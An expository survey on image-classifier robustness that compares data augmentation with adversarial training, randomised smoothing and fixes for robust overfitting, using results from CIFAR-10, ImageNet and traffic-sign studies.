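Collections of hundreds of millions of web pictures already include some with fog, blur, noise and bad exposure. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched one such public collection, LAION, and easily found pictures that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C. For networks trained on such data, ImageNet-C no longer tests robustness to unfamiliar corruptions, and a high score may only mean that the training set contained similar pictures. Mintun and colleagues found the same problem with augmentation.

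Li and colleagues designed six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, one covers it with stickers, and one changes the brightness of neighbouring squares in a checkerboard pattern. They tested 58 networks and 19 people on 16 broad classes. Networks with similar scores on ImageNet-C differed widely on these distortions, and many did much worse. The best networks still matched or beat the best human participants, so training on very large datasets can make networks robust to much more than familiar kinds of damage.

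Older figures from Mintun and colleagues are consistent with this. A large network trained on a huge set of loosely labelled photographs had an error of 38.1% on ImageNet-C and 39.2% on ImageNet-C-bar. ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix had a similar error on ImageNet-C (41.0%) but a much higher one on ImageNet-C-bar (48.3%). The larger network had other advantages too, but its robustness did not depend on which of the two sets of corruptions it was tested on.

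The results on photographs of prints are more mixed. On ImageNet-ES Diverse with automatic exposure, an OpenCLIP network trained on two billion captioned web images scored 38.8%, barely more than the augmented ResNet-50's 36.2%. The ResNet-50 has less than a third as many weights. The largest DINOv2 network, trained on 142 million selected photographs, scored 62.8%. When Yuan and colleagues used large, clear prints, the same OpenCLIP network recognised all of them, while the augmented ResNet-50 recognised only 71%.

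Large datasets have not made augmentation unnecessary, since even DINOv2 trains on random crops. Augmentation also helps when engineers adapt a trained network to a new task. Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on the 200-class set of small images. With standard augmentation, its accuracy on corrupted images was 54.6%, more than twice that of a small network trained from scratch. TrivialAugment with noise and random erasing raised it to 57.7%, and stylised synthetic images raised it to 62.0% without reducing accuracy on clean images.

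## Adversarial training: average case against worst case

An attacker designs a change to fool a particular network, whereas fog alters a picture in the same way for every network. Adversarial training prepares a network for such attacks by searching for changes that cause it to make errors. How well random alterations can replace that search depends mainly on how many quantities the attacker can vary. They are a better substitute when the attacker can choose only the angle of a rotation than when the attacker can alter all 3,072 brightness values in a CIFAR-10 image.

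### From an average to a maximum

Augmented training averages the loss over the alterations that a policy can make to an image. Adversarial training uses the largest loss instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem. For n training images and a budget ε, training looks for the weights w that minimise

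L_adv(w) = (1/n) · Σᵢ max_δ ℓ(f(xᵢ + δ; w), yᵢ), where |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every value j

Both methods average the loss over the n images and differ only in how they treat the possible changes to each image. Suppose there are 1,000 allowed changes to the horse photograph, and the loss is 0.1 for 999 of them and 5 for the last. Augmented training minimizes the average loss over these changes, which is already low at about 0.105, while adversarial training minimizes the maximum, which is 5, and so works on the one change that fools the network.

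A small maximum loss also guarantees that the network classifies the image correctly under every change within the budget, which a small average does not. With the usual logarithmic loss, a value below log 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the correct label has more than half of the probability, so the guarantee holds when the largest loss for an image is below this value. In practice, the guarantee can't be obtained for large networks, because a search finds a large loss without proving that it is the largest.

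Other goals fall between the average case and the worst case. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes one called probabilistic robustness, which requires a network to withstand most changes instead of all of them and takes considerably less computation than adversarial training. In the example, ignoring the worst 1% of changes would give a loss of 0.1.

### One gradient step

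To find a damaging change, the program can use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one such gradient:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓℓ(f(x; w), y))

The method changes every value by the full budget, upwards if that raises the loss and downwards otherwise. With a budget of 8, a red value of 120 becomes 128 or 112, regardless of the size of its gradient. If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other change within the budget would raise it more.

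On MNIST, where brightness runs from 0 to 1, this attack with a budget of 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of the test digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. The budget is large, but people can still read the altered digits because MNIST digits are almost pure black and white. Goodfellow and colleagues then trained the same kind of network on an equal mix of the ordinary loss and the loss on adversarial examples, recomputing the examples as the weights changed. The error on adversarial examples fell to 17.9%.

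The error on unaltered digits fell too, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached 0.78%. On this dataset, adversarial training therefore also provided the benefit of ordinary augmentation. This result was not obvious, because engineers usually choose alterations they expect in the test data, such as shifts, whereas adversarial patterns rarely occur by chance.

### Many gradient steps

The loss of a real network is not exactly linear, so a single step can miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues used a repeated version, projected gradient descent:

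1. Start from a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. If a value has left the budget, set it back to the nearest allowed value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then train the network on the result.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓℓ(f(xₜ; w), y)))

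where Π sets values back into the budget. For CIFAR-10, the researchers took seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. A value that starts at 120 and always moves up passes through 122, 124 and 126, reaches 128 and stays there.

Training on the worst change found by the search needs some justification, because the worst change is different after every update of the weights. By Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation, if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum, a step that lowers the loss at that point also lowers the maximum. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, but the adversarial loss fell steadily in the experiments.

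Seven steps need seven extra gradients for every update of the weights, which makes training take about eight times as long. The first results on CIFAR-10, from 2017, were far better than earlier ones but still modest. A wide convolutional network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. Very small networks gave every image the same label after adversarial training, although ordinary training worked for them.

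To check whether the search was missing changed images with much higher loss, Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different changed images with nearly the same loss. This suggests that gradient methods will not find changed images with much higher loss, though other kinds of search might.

Later defences often looked stronger than they were because their designers had tested them with weak attacks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites a 2020 test of 49 defences with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. For 13 of the defences, robust accuracy was more than 10 points lower than previously reported. The paper still describes adversarial training as the most effective defence in practice.

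The loss of clean accuracy has also remained. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, found that part of this loss may be unnecessary. They identified the training images that could be attacked with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget, and limited the changes to those images to that size. Robustness hardly changed and clean accuracy improved. When they weakened the changes to the other images, robustness fell a lot. So training needs full-strength worst-case changes for most images, but apparently not for those closest to another class.

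### How one-step training fails

Training with the one-step attack would avoid most of the extra computation, but it can fail in a way that is hard to notice. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) describes such a failure in a small network trained on CIFAR-10. Within one pass through the data, accuracy under a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%. The network still resisted the one-step attack, so the training loss did not show the failure.

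Measurements every 100 batches showed that, before the collapse, the one-step attack and the repeated attack changed the image in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82 between them. Afterwards the cosine was 0. The gradient at the original image no longer pointed towards damaging changes, although such changes still existed nearby. Because the one-step attack no longer found them, the network was in effect training on clean images. Its accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80% over the 100 batches in which the collapse occurred.

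Pan's remedy uses a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights do. When accuracy under a ten-step attack on validation images drops by more than 8 points, the program resets the weights to the average. Together with changes to the loss, this gave a robust accuracy of 50.5% on CIFAR-10 in about an hour of training. Repeated-attack training took about two hours and reached 44.3%, or 50.5% with averaged weights. None of Pan's four runs collapsed, but four runs are too few to rule out a high failure rate.

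One-step adversarial training is less likely to collapse when the network has already learned from other data. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), fine-tuning a whole network with the one-step attack caused a collapse only at a budget of 16, twice the usual size. Training from scratch can fail at a budget of 7.

### Why random changes cancel out

Random noise is weaker than even a one-step attack of the same size, because it doesn't use the gradient or any other information about the network. A calculation with a linear classifier shows how much weaker it is.

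Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds up the results. It answers "horse" if the total is above some threshold. An alteration adds δⱼ to each value, which shifts the total by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d

With a budget of ε = 8, each term lies between −8 and 8. If the program picks +8 or −8 at random for every value, about half of the terms are positive and half negative, and they mostly cancel. The sum has mean 0 and variance dε², so a typical shift is

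ε√d = 8 · √3,072 ≈ 443

An attacker who knows the weights gives every δⱼ the opposite sign to its weight. All the terms then push the same way, and the shift is

εd = 8 · 3,072 = 24,576

The worst case is √d ≈ 55 times the typical random one. Neither change alters any value by more than 8.

If the horse photograph scores 5,000 above the threshold, the attacker can push the score below it by changing each value by less than 2. Random noise with the full budget of 8 would have to shift the score by more than 11 times the typical amount, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10²⁷.

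Drawing many random patterns and keeping the worst helps very little. The most damaging of a million patterns would typically shift the score by about 2,150, or 9% of the worst case. The chance of a random pattern matching the worst case exactly is the same as that of calling 3,072 coin tosses correctly, about 1 in 10⁹²⁵.

The factor of 55 assumes that the weights are equal in size. In general, a typical random shift is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The worst shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √d for equal weights and 1 for a classifier that uses only one pixel. Larger images allow a larger ratio, since √d is about 388 at 224 × 224 pixels.

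The two kinds of training therefore put very different pressure on the weights. Let m be the margin, the amount by which the score favours the correct label, and let the loss be log(1 + e^−m). For a linear classifier, the loss on the worst change is exactly

log(1 + e^−(m − ε‖w‖₁))

Adversarial training subtracts the full ε‖w‖₁ from every margin. In the example, the margin falls from 5,000 to −19,576, so training has to change the weights. With random noise, the margin stays between about 4,100 and 5,900 in 95% of draws. The loss is practically zero across that range, so training barely changes the weights.

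Goodfellow and colleagues checked this with their MNIST network by training it on random noise instead of adversarial examples:

| Training | Error on one-step adversarial examples |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| Noise of +0.25 or −0.25 on every pixel | 86.2% |
| Noise spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25 | 90.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 17.9% |

The noise had the same budget as the attack and brought almost no protection.

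Random noise can improve robustness more if the loss also changes. Khan and colleagues add noise to the training images and penalise the network whenever its internal representation moves more than a fixed multiple of the distance the image moved. Sampling noise takes much less computation than searching for attacks. Their best network kept about 53% accuracy on MNIST under a repeated attack with a budget of 0.2. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 89% with a larger budget of 0.3, so training with noise is still far behind.

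### Does the calculation hold for deep networks?

Deep networks are not linear, so the factor of √d might not apply to them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, addressed this with proofs and measurements. They studied the decision boundary, the set of images at which a network switches from one label to another, and compared two distances. The first is the distance from an image to the nearest point of the boundary. The second is the distance to the boundary when the attacker may only combine m randomly chosen directions. For a linear classifier, the second distance is about

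√(d/m)

times the first. With m = 1 the attacker has a single random direction, and the factor is √d. With m = d the attacker has complete freedom, and the factor is 1.

They proved that nearly the same rule holds for a curved boundary if it bends little enough over these distances. They then measured the two distances for four convolutional networks, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. With a hundredth of the directions, the rule predicts a ratio of 10 between the distances, and the measured averages were between 10.4 and 11. The networks' boundaries were therefore flat enough for the linear calculation to approximate the ratio well.

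The evidence is weaker for purely random noise. The proof requires a flatter decision boundary when the noise has fewer directions to choose from, and the measurements didn't go below a hundredth of all directions. The networks also date from before 2016 and were trained in the ordinary way.

The results do show that an attacker can succeed using a small fraction of the possible directions. With a random 1% of them, the smallest successful change is only about ten times as large as it is when all directions are available, and it may still be hard to see in a large photograph.

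*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents evidence against a stricter version of the linear explanation. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they follow a single linear formula within each small region of possible images. If that version were true, an image and its one-step adversarial example would be in the same region. But the two were in different regions, and the path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction.

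However, a line made of many short pieces can still be nearly straight, and the calculation only needs the boundary to be nearly flat. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) gives another reason to keep the approximate version. Near-linearity explains why a single gradient step finds adversarial examples so easily, which geometric arguments don't explain, even though they can prove that such examples are common.

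Mądry and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how accurate the linear approximation is. In an exactly linear classifier with two classes, one step would find the worst change, and further steps would add nothing. On CIFAR-10, further steps lowered accuracy from 56.1% to 45.8%. The network's nonlinearity therefore matters, but much less than whether the change is a gradient step or random noise.

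### Rotations and shifts

A photographer who tilts the camera cannot choose 3,072 values separately. A rotation with a shift has three settings: the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift. Random search has a much better chance here. If a share p of the allowed alterations fools the network, the chance that k random draws all miss is

(1 − p)ᵏ

If p is 10%, ten draws all miss 35% of the time, and fifty draws all miss only 0.5% of the time. For the linear classifier with pixel noise, p was below 10⁻²⁷, so no feasible number of draws would have helped.

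With so few settings, a program can also try a grid of values and come close to the true worst case. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image. It tested 31 angles and 5 shifts along each axis, or 775 combinations per image, and counted an image as correct only if the network was right on all of them.

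An ordinary CIFAR-10 network labelled 92.6% of unaltered images correctly and 60.9% of randomly altered ones. Its accuracy fell to 20.1% on the worst of ten random alterations of each image, and to 2.8% on the worst alteration in the grid. Ten random draws therefore found most of the failures. If every image had been equally easy to fool, accuracy on the worst of ten would have been below 1% (0.609¹⁰), so some images evidently fail at only a few angles.

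Gradient search did badly at this task, leaving the same network with 62.7% accuracy even after 200 steps. The loss rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so a search that only climbs soon stops at a small peak. Gradient search does better than random draws on pixel changes, where it finds in a few steps what random draws would never find.

Engstrom and colleagues compared training with ordinary random augmentation to training with a worst-of-ten method. The worst-of-ten method draws ten random alterations of each image, computes the loss on all of them and trains only on the one with the highest loss. It needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, while ordinary training needs one of each, so it takes roughly six times as long.

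| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | Random alteration | Worst of the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training on pixels | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
| ImageNet, standard | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
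| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

On CIFAR-10, random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by 56 points, and training on the hardest of ten random draws added another 10. On MNIST, choosing the hardest of ten added only 1.5 points, raising accuracy from 95.8% to 97.3%. These results fit the idea that random and worst-case training perform similarly when few quantities can vary.

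The ImageNet results fit it badly. Random augmentation raised worst-case accuracy by only 1.5 points, while worst-of-ten training raised it by 21. But random augmentation also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 10 points, and worst-of-ten training did not, though it used the same kinds of alteration. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain this loss. If something else went wrong in the random runs, the comparison exaggerates the value of training on the hardest of ten alterations.

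A network that withstands one kind of worst-case change may have no protection against another. Adversarial training on pixel changes hardly helped with rotations and shifts, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy under the worst of these from 26.0% to 1.2%.

Random alterations can also help at test time. Engstrom and colleagues classified several randomly rotated and shifted copies of each test image and took a majority vote. This raised worst-case accuracy from 71.2% to 81.5% for a CIFAR-10 network given worst-of-ten training over a slightly wider range of rotations and shifts.

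### Twenty-four physical transformations

*Beyond Lp Norms*, a Microsoft and Princeton University study by Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, extended the test to 24 transformations in five groups: geometry, noise, blur, lighting and weather. For each transformation, the researchers generated 50 random versions of every test image and counted the image as correct only if the network classified all 50 correctly. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 averaged 21.4% accuracy over the 24 tests.

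They then trained a network on images that were each altered by one randomly chosen transformation at a random setting. This raised the average to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%. They present the method as a form of robust training, but it is ordinary data augmentation because it does not search for the worst transformation. Sehwag and colleagues compared it with worst-of-ten training on a ten-class part of ImageNet and found that it gave similar clean and worst-case accuracy with a sixth of the computation.

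This seems to contradict the ImageNet result for rotations and shifts, but the two experiments differ. The comparison with worst-of-ten training used ten classes instead of 1,000, which makes errors less likely. Fifty random draws are also a weaker test than a grid of 775 combinations, because they could miss an image that fails at only one or two angles. The starting point of 21.4% is low partly because the comparison network was trained with no augmentation, not even crops.

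For some of the 24 transformations, the test is much weaker than "worst case" suggests. The largest gain was against noise, at 38.1 points on average, compared with 21.0 points for geometric changes. But noise gives every pixel its own random value, so 50 random patterns are unlikely to include one close to the worst possible. In the linear example, the worst of 50 patterns would typically shift the score by a little over twice the typical amount, while the true worst case would shift it by 55 times the typical amount. Withstanding 50 random noise patterns is therefore evidence that a network can handle noise, but it doesn't show that the network can handle an attack.

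Sehwag and colleagues confirmed this on the ten-class set. A network trained on all the physical transformations had 0% accuracy when an attacker could change the pixels within a budget of only 2/255. Adding pixel attacks to the training mix raised accuracy under such attacks to 64% and reduced robustness to the physical transformations by only 1% to 5%.

Training on one kind of change also protected the network mostly against changes in the same group. On ImageNet, training on one geometric transformation raised accuracy on the other geometric ones by 10 points on average, and training on one lighting change raised accuracy on the other by 20. Across groups, training lowered accuracy by 0.25 points on average, and training on one kind of blur lowered accuracy under lighting changes by 6 points. An engineer therefore gains more from covering all the expected kinds of change than from searching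 for the worst case of one kind.

### Snow and rain on traffic signs

Snow and rain have no simple settings such as an angle. A program can instead learn to produce them. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, used a generating network G(x, z), which takes a clean picture x of a traffic sign and a list of numbers z and returns the same sign in bad weather. Different values of z give different snow or rain. The min-max problem keeps its form, but the search is now over z instead of the pixels:

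min_w (1/n) · Σᵢ max_z ℓ(f(G(xᵢ, z); w), yᵢ)

They compared several ways of choosing z for each training image:

- Random: draw one z.
- Worst of ten: draw ten and keep the one with the highest loss.
- Gradient: take ten gradient steps in z that raise the loss.
- Hybrid: begin the gradient steps from a random z, or from the worst of ten.

The training set had 19,610 clean pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of signs from 14 classes. In every method, the network trained on each clean picture and its altered copy. The test pictures came from an existing dataset with five levels of snow and rain. The table gives accuracy at the highest level, averaged over five runs, for networks that trained on strong or mild weather.

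| Choice of z | Snow, strong in training | Rain, strong in training | Rain, mild in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 59.2% | 66.1% |
| Worst of ten | 76.2% | 59.5% | – |
| Gradient | 75.8% | 62.8% | 70.2% |

For snow, the search made no significant difference. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between random and gradient training runs from −1.3 to 1.9 points, so any real advantage of either method is small. For rain, gradient training was about 4 points better than random training, with an interval from 1 to 7 points. Calibration, which is how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy, did not differ significantly between the two methods for either kind of weather.

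The strength of the rain in training mattered more than whether training used random draws or gradient search. With either method, training on mild rain instead of strong rain raised accuracy in the heaviest rain by about 7 points, which is unexpected. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues found the opposite for snow, with strong snow in training working better by 2 to 3 points. An engineer with limited computing time would probably do better to try several strengths with random draws than to run one gradient search.

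The hybrids gave no clear benefit. Starting the gradient steps from the worst of ten draws reached 60.1% in the heaviest rain, less than gradient training alone, and needed both searches. Of the methods whose training the researchers timed, gradient training was the slowest, followed by worst-of-ten and then random.

Adversarial training on pixels did not help with the weather. With perturbations of up to 8/255, it reached 54.0% accuracy in the heaviest rain, below the 57.9% of a network trained only on clean pictures. AugMix did much worse, at 29.7%, although it had greatly improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. The researchers left out its consistency loss, which may explain part of its low accuracy. The comparison also favours the generating network, which had learned from pictures of the same weather.

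All the classifiers had only two convolutional layers, and the experiments covered only one dataset and two kinds of weather. Results could differ for larger networks. They could also differ if the generating network produced more varied weather, because random draws from a larger range of z could miss more cases.

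## Where the two methods overlap and how they combine

Training on images with random noise is a poor defence against attacks, but it changes a network in much the same way as adversarial training does. Both methods make the network less sensitive to fine-grained disturbance, and both can make it less accurate on foggy or low-contrast images.

### Fine detail and broad changes

A program can break any image into waves, which are regular stripes of light and dark. A wave with few stripes across the image has a low frequency and represents broad changes, such as the step from a bright sky to a dark field. A wave with many stripes has a high frequency and represents fine detail, such as the hairs of a horse's coat. Photographs are strongest at low frequencies, while random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so noise disturbs fine detail much more in proportion to what the photograph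 contains. Fog and lost contrast mainly change the low frequencies.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared CIFAR-10 networks trained with mirroring and crops alone, with added Gaussian noise, and with adversarial training. They drew a sensitivity map for each network, on which every point stands for one wave. The researchers added that wave to 1,000 test images and recorded the error rate. The altered image is

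x̃ = x + r · v · U

where U is the wave, v sets its strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random.

The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Noise training and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the lowest. When the added noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error rate was less than half that of the other two networks.

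The same pattern appears on CIFAR-10-C. In the table, "filter" is a network that received only images with the fine detail filtered out. AutoAugment ran without its brightness and contrast operations.

| Test images | Mirroring and crops | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | Filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
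| Frosted glass | 56.8% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |
| Average of all corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 86.1% |

Yin and colleagues attribute the losses to noise and adversarial changes making fine detail unreliable, so that the network depends more on broad changes, which fog and low contrast disturb. The filter supports this explanation. It only removes fine detail, yet it produced the same average as noise training and also lowered accuracy in fog and at low contrast.

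The loss in accuracy depends on the strength of the corruption. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on contrast changes by only 5 points on average across the five strengths. In earlier experiments by Ford and colleagues, which Yin and colleagues cite, it lowered accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29% on the most severe contrast change.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, found the same preference inside a network. They measured the ratio of the uniform part of the first layer's response to the part that varies across the image. It rose from about 1 to 2.0 during ordinary training and to 6.4 during adversarial training.

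Removing fine detail from every input, for example with JPEG compression, fails to block attacks, though some engineers have tried it. Yin and colleagues' maps show that an ordinary network is sensitive at nearly all frequencies, so an attacker can use the ones that compression leaves in place. Against adversarially trained networks, successful attacks already consist mostly of low frequencies. An attacker may not even need a gradient, since adding certain single waves at high strength lowered accuracy on ImageNet to less than 10%, although people could still recognise the pictures.

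### Why fog-like noise did not help with fog

Yin and colleagues tested whether training on noise with the same frequencies as fog would protect a network against fog, as noise training protects against noise. They measured how strongly the fog corruption changes each frequency and generated random noise with the same strength at each one. Training on this noise made the network less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest fog strength and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest.

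Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can ignore fine detail more easily than broad changes, because photographs carry most of their information at low frequencies. Another likely reason is that the random noise matched the strength of each wave in the fog, but not how the waves line up to form a pale layer over the whole scene.

AutoAugment, a varied policy, avoided most of the trade-off. It raised accuracy in fog and at low contrast as well as under noise and blur, and lowered it only on pixelated images. Its designers had tuned it for clean accuracy. The result supports Mintun and colleagues' case for broad policies.

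### Randomised smoothing: noise with a guarantee

Noise can also give a guaranteed defence through randomised smoothing. An engineer trains a network on images with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. To classify a new photograph, a program makes many noisy copies, runs the network on each and returns the most common answer.

Suppose that the network answers "horse" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that the vote stays the same for every change to the photograph shorter than

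R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. A normally distributed quantity has probability p of falling below its mean plus Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, so with σ = 0.25, R is about 0.58 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

A linear classifier shows where the formula comes from. If the photograph lies at distance m from the decision boundary, the noise leaves it on the "horse" side with probability p = Φ(m/σ), so m = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). An attacker who moves the photograph a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers this probability to Φ((m − r)/σ). The probability stays above one half as long as r is less than m, which equals R. The proof shows that no shorter move can change the vote of any other classifier with the same p, so the formula holds for any network.

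Training on random noise gave almost no protection in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiment. Noise can still provide a guarantee, but the guarantee applies to the vote, not to the network's answer on a single image, and the noise must be far larger than the change it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical length of 0.25 · √3,072 ≈ 14, which is 24 times the guaranteed radius of 0.58. An attacker who spreads a change of length 0.58 evenly over all 3,072 values can alter each by about 2.7 out of 255, only a third of the usual budget of 8.

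The program also has to estimate p from a limited number of copies. If the network labels all of 1,000 copies "horse", the program can establish with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies the radius grows to 0.95, but the computation is a hundred times greater. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed 49% accuracy against changes of length up to 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, alters each value by about a third of one brightness level.

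### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training is still the usual choice for larger perturbation budgets, but it overfits badly, so augmentation seemed an obvious remedy. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. Its robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Over the same period, robust accuracy on the training images kept rising.

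Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. The decline is gradual, unlike the sudden collapse that can occur in one-step training. Larger networks were more robust at their peak but still declined. In ordinary training, by contrast, a network can fit every training image and still keep its test accuracy.

The simplest remedy was to stop early. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images, measured robust accuracy on them during training, and kept the version of the network that scored highest. With this change, Mądry and colleagues' original method matched newer ones that had seemed much better. Rice's team then tested whether stronger augmentation could improve robust accuracy more than early stopping did. The table gives the robust accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

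| Method | Highest during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3% | 53.1% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra web images, labelled by a classifier | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Cutout and mixup slowed the decline in robust accuracy but hardly raised its peak. Only the extra images raised the peak, and even they had to be combined with early stopping, because robust accuracy varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next. Other groups also found that augmentation beyond mirroring and cropping added nothing, and this was the accepted view for about a year.

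### CutMix and weight averaging

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, overturned that view by combining augmentation with weight averaging. During training, the program keeps a second set of weights, w′, and moves it slightly towards the current weights w after every step:

w′ ← τw′ + (1 − τ)w

With τ = 0.999, w′ is roughly an average over the last 1,000 steps, or about ten passes through CIFAR-10 in this setup. The finished network uses w′. The table shows robust accuracy for a wide convolutional network with 36 million weights, trained with early stopping in every case.

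| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.3% | 49.7% |
| Random crops | 53.7% | 54.4% |
| CutMix | about 52.5% | 57.5% |

Without averaging, CutMix slightly lowered robust accuracy, which is consistent with the earlier failures. With averaging, it raised robust accuracy by 3 points over crops and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 86.1%. The first row shows that the older view was too broad, since random crops alone added 11 points. The disagreement was only about whether stronger augmentation policies could add to the gain from crops.

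Rebuffi and colleagues explain the result by comparing versions of the network from different points in one training run. With CutMix, three versions had about the same robust accuracy but failed on different images. Out of 10,000 test images, each version misclassified, on average, 888 that the other two got right. Combining the versions therefore corrects many individual errors, as a vote would. Adversarially trained networks respond almost linearly to small changes, so averaging their weights has nearly the same effect as averaging their predictions. With crops alone, robust overfitting makes the later versions worse, and the average includes them.

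Mixup gained only 0.9 points over crops, much less than CutMix. The researchers suggest that blending two photographs destroys fine local patterns, whereas a pasted patch keeps them intact. CutMix also added only half a point on photographs of house numbers, where neighbouring digits often appear in the same picture and a patch can easily bring in another digit. A larger network with 267 million weights reached 60.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, the highest at the time without extra data.

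### How hard and how varied the copies should be

Weight averaging turned out not to be essential. Li and Spratling (2023), in *Data Augmentation Alone Can Improve Adversarial Training*, measured two properties of a policy and designed one that improved robustness without it. They defined the hardness of an alteration as

hardness = robust accuracy on ordinary test images / robust accuracy on altered test images

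for a network that had received adversarial training without augmentation. That network scored 46.9% on ordinary images. A rotation that lowers its score to 30% therefore has a hardness of 1.56. The other property, diversity, is the variety of the copies at a given hardness.

Harder alterations reduced robust overfitting. Up to a point they also raised robust accuracy, usually while lowering clean accuracy. Beyond that point both accuracies fell because the network could no longer fit the altered images. More diverse alterations generally raised both accuracies. For example, blanking out a square at a random place worked much better than blanking out a square of the same size at the same place every time, and choosing from ten kinds of alteration worked better than using one.

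Their new crop, Cropshift, uses this finding. It cuts a set number of rows and columns from the edges, splitting them at random between the four sides, and places the remaining piece at a random position on a black background. The full policy, IDBH, adds mirroring, a colour or shape change and random erasing. The table compares policies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, without weight averaging. The narrow network has far fewer weights than ResNet-18.

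| Augmentation | Narrow network, peak | ResNet-18, peak | ResNet-18, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirroring and crops | 45.1% | 48.2% | 42.5% |
| Cutout | 45.2% | 49.2% | 47.8% |
| AutoAugment | 42.6% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| TrivialAugment | 42.1% | 48.8% | 48.6% |
| IDBH | 46.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |

IDBH's gain of 2.5 points on ResNet-18 is modest, but clean accuracy also rose. On a much wider network, robust accuracy rose from 53.4% to 55.8%, and to 57.7% when the researchers added weight averaging.

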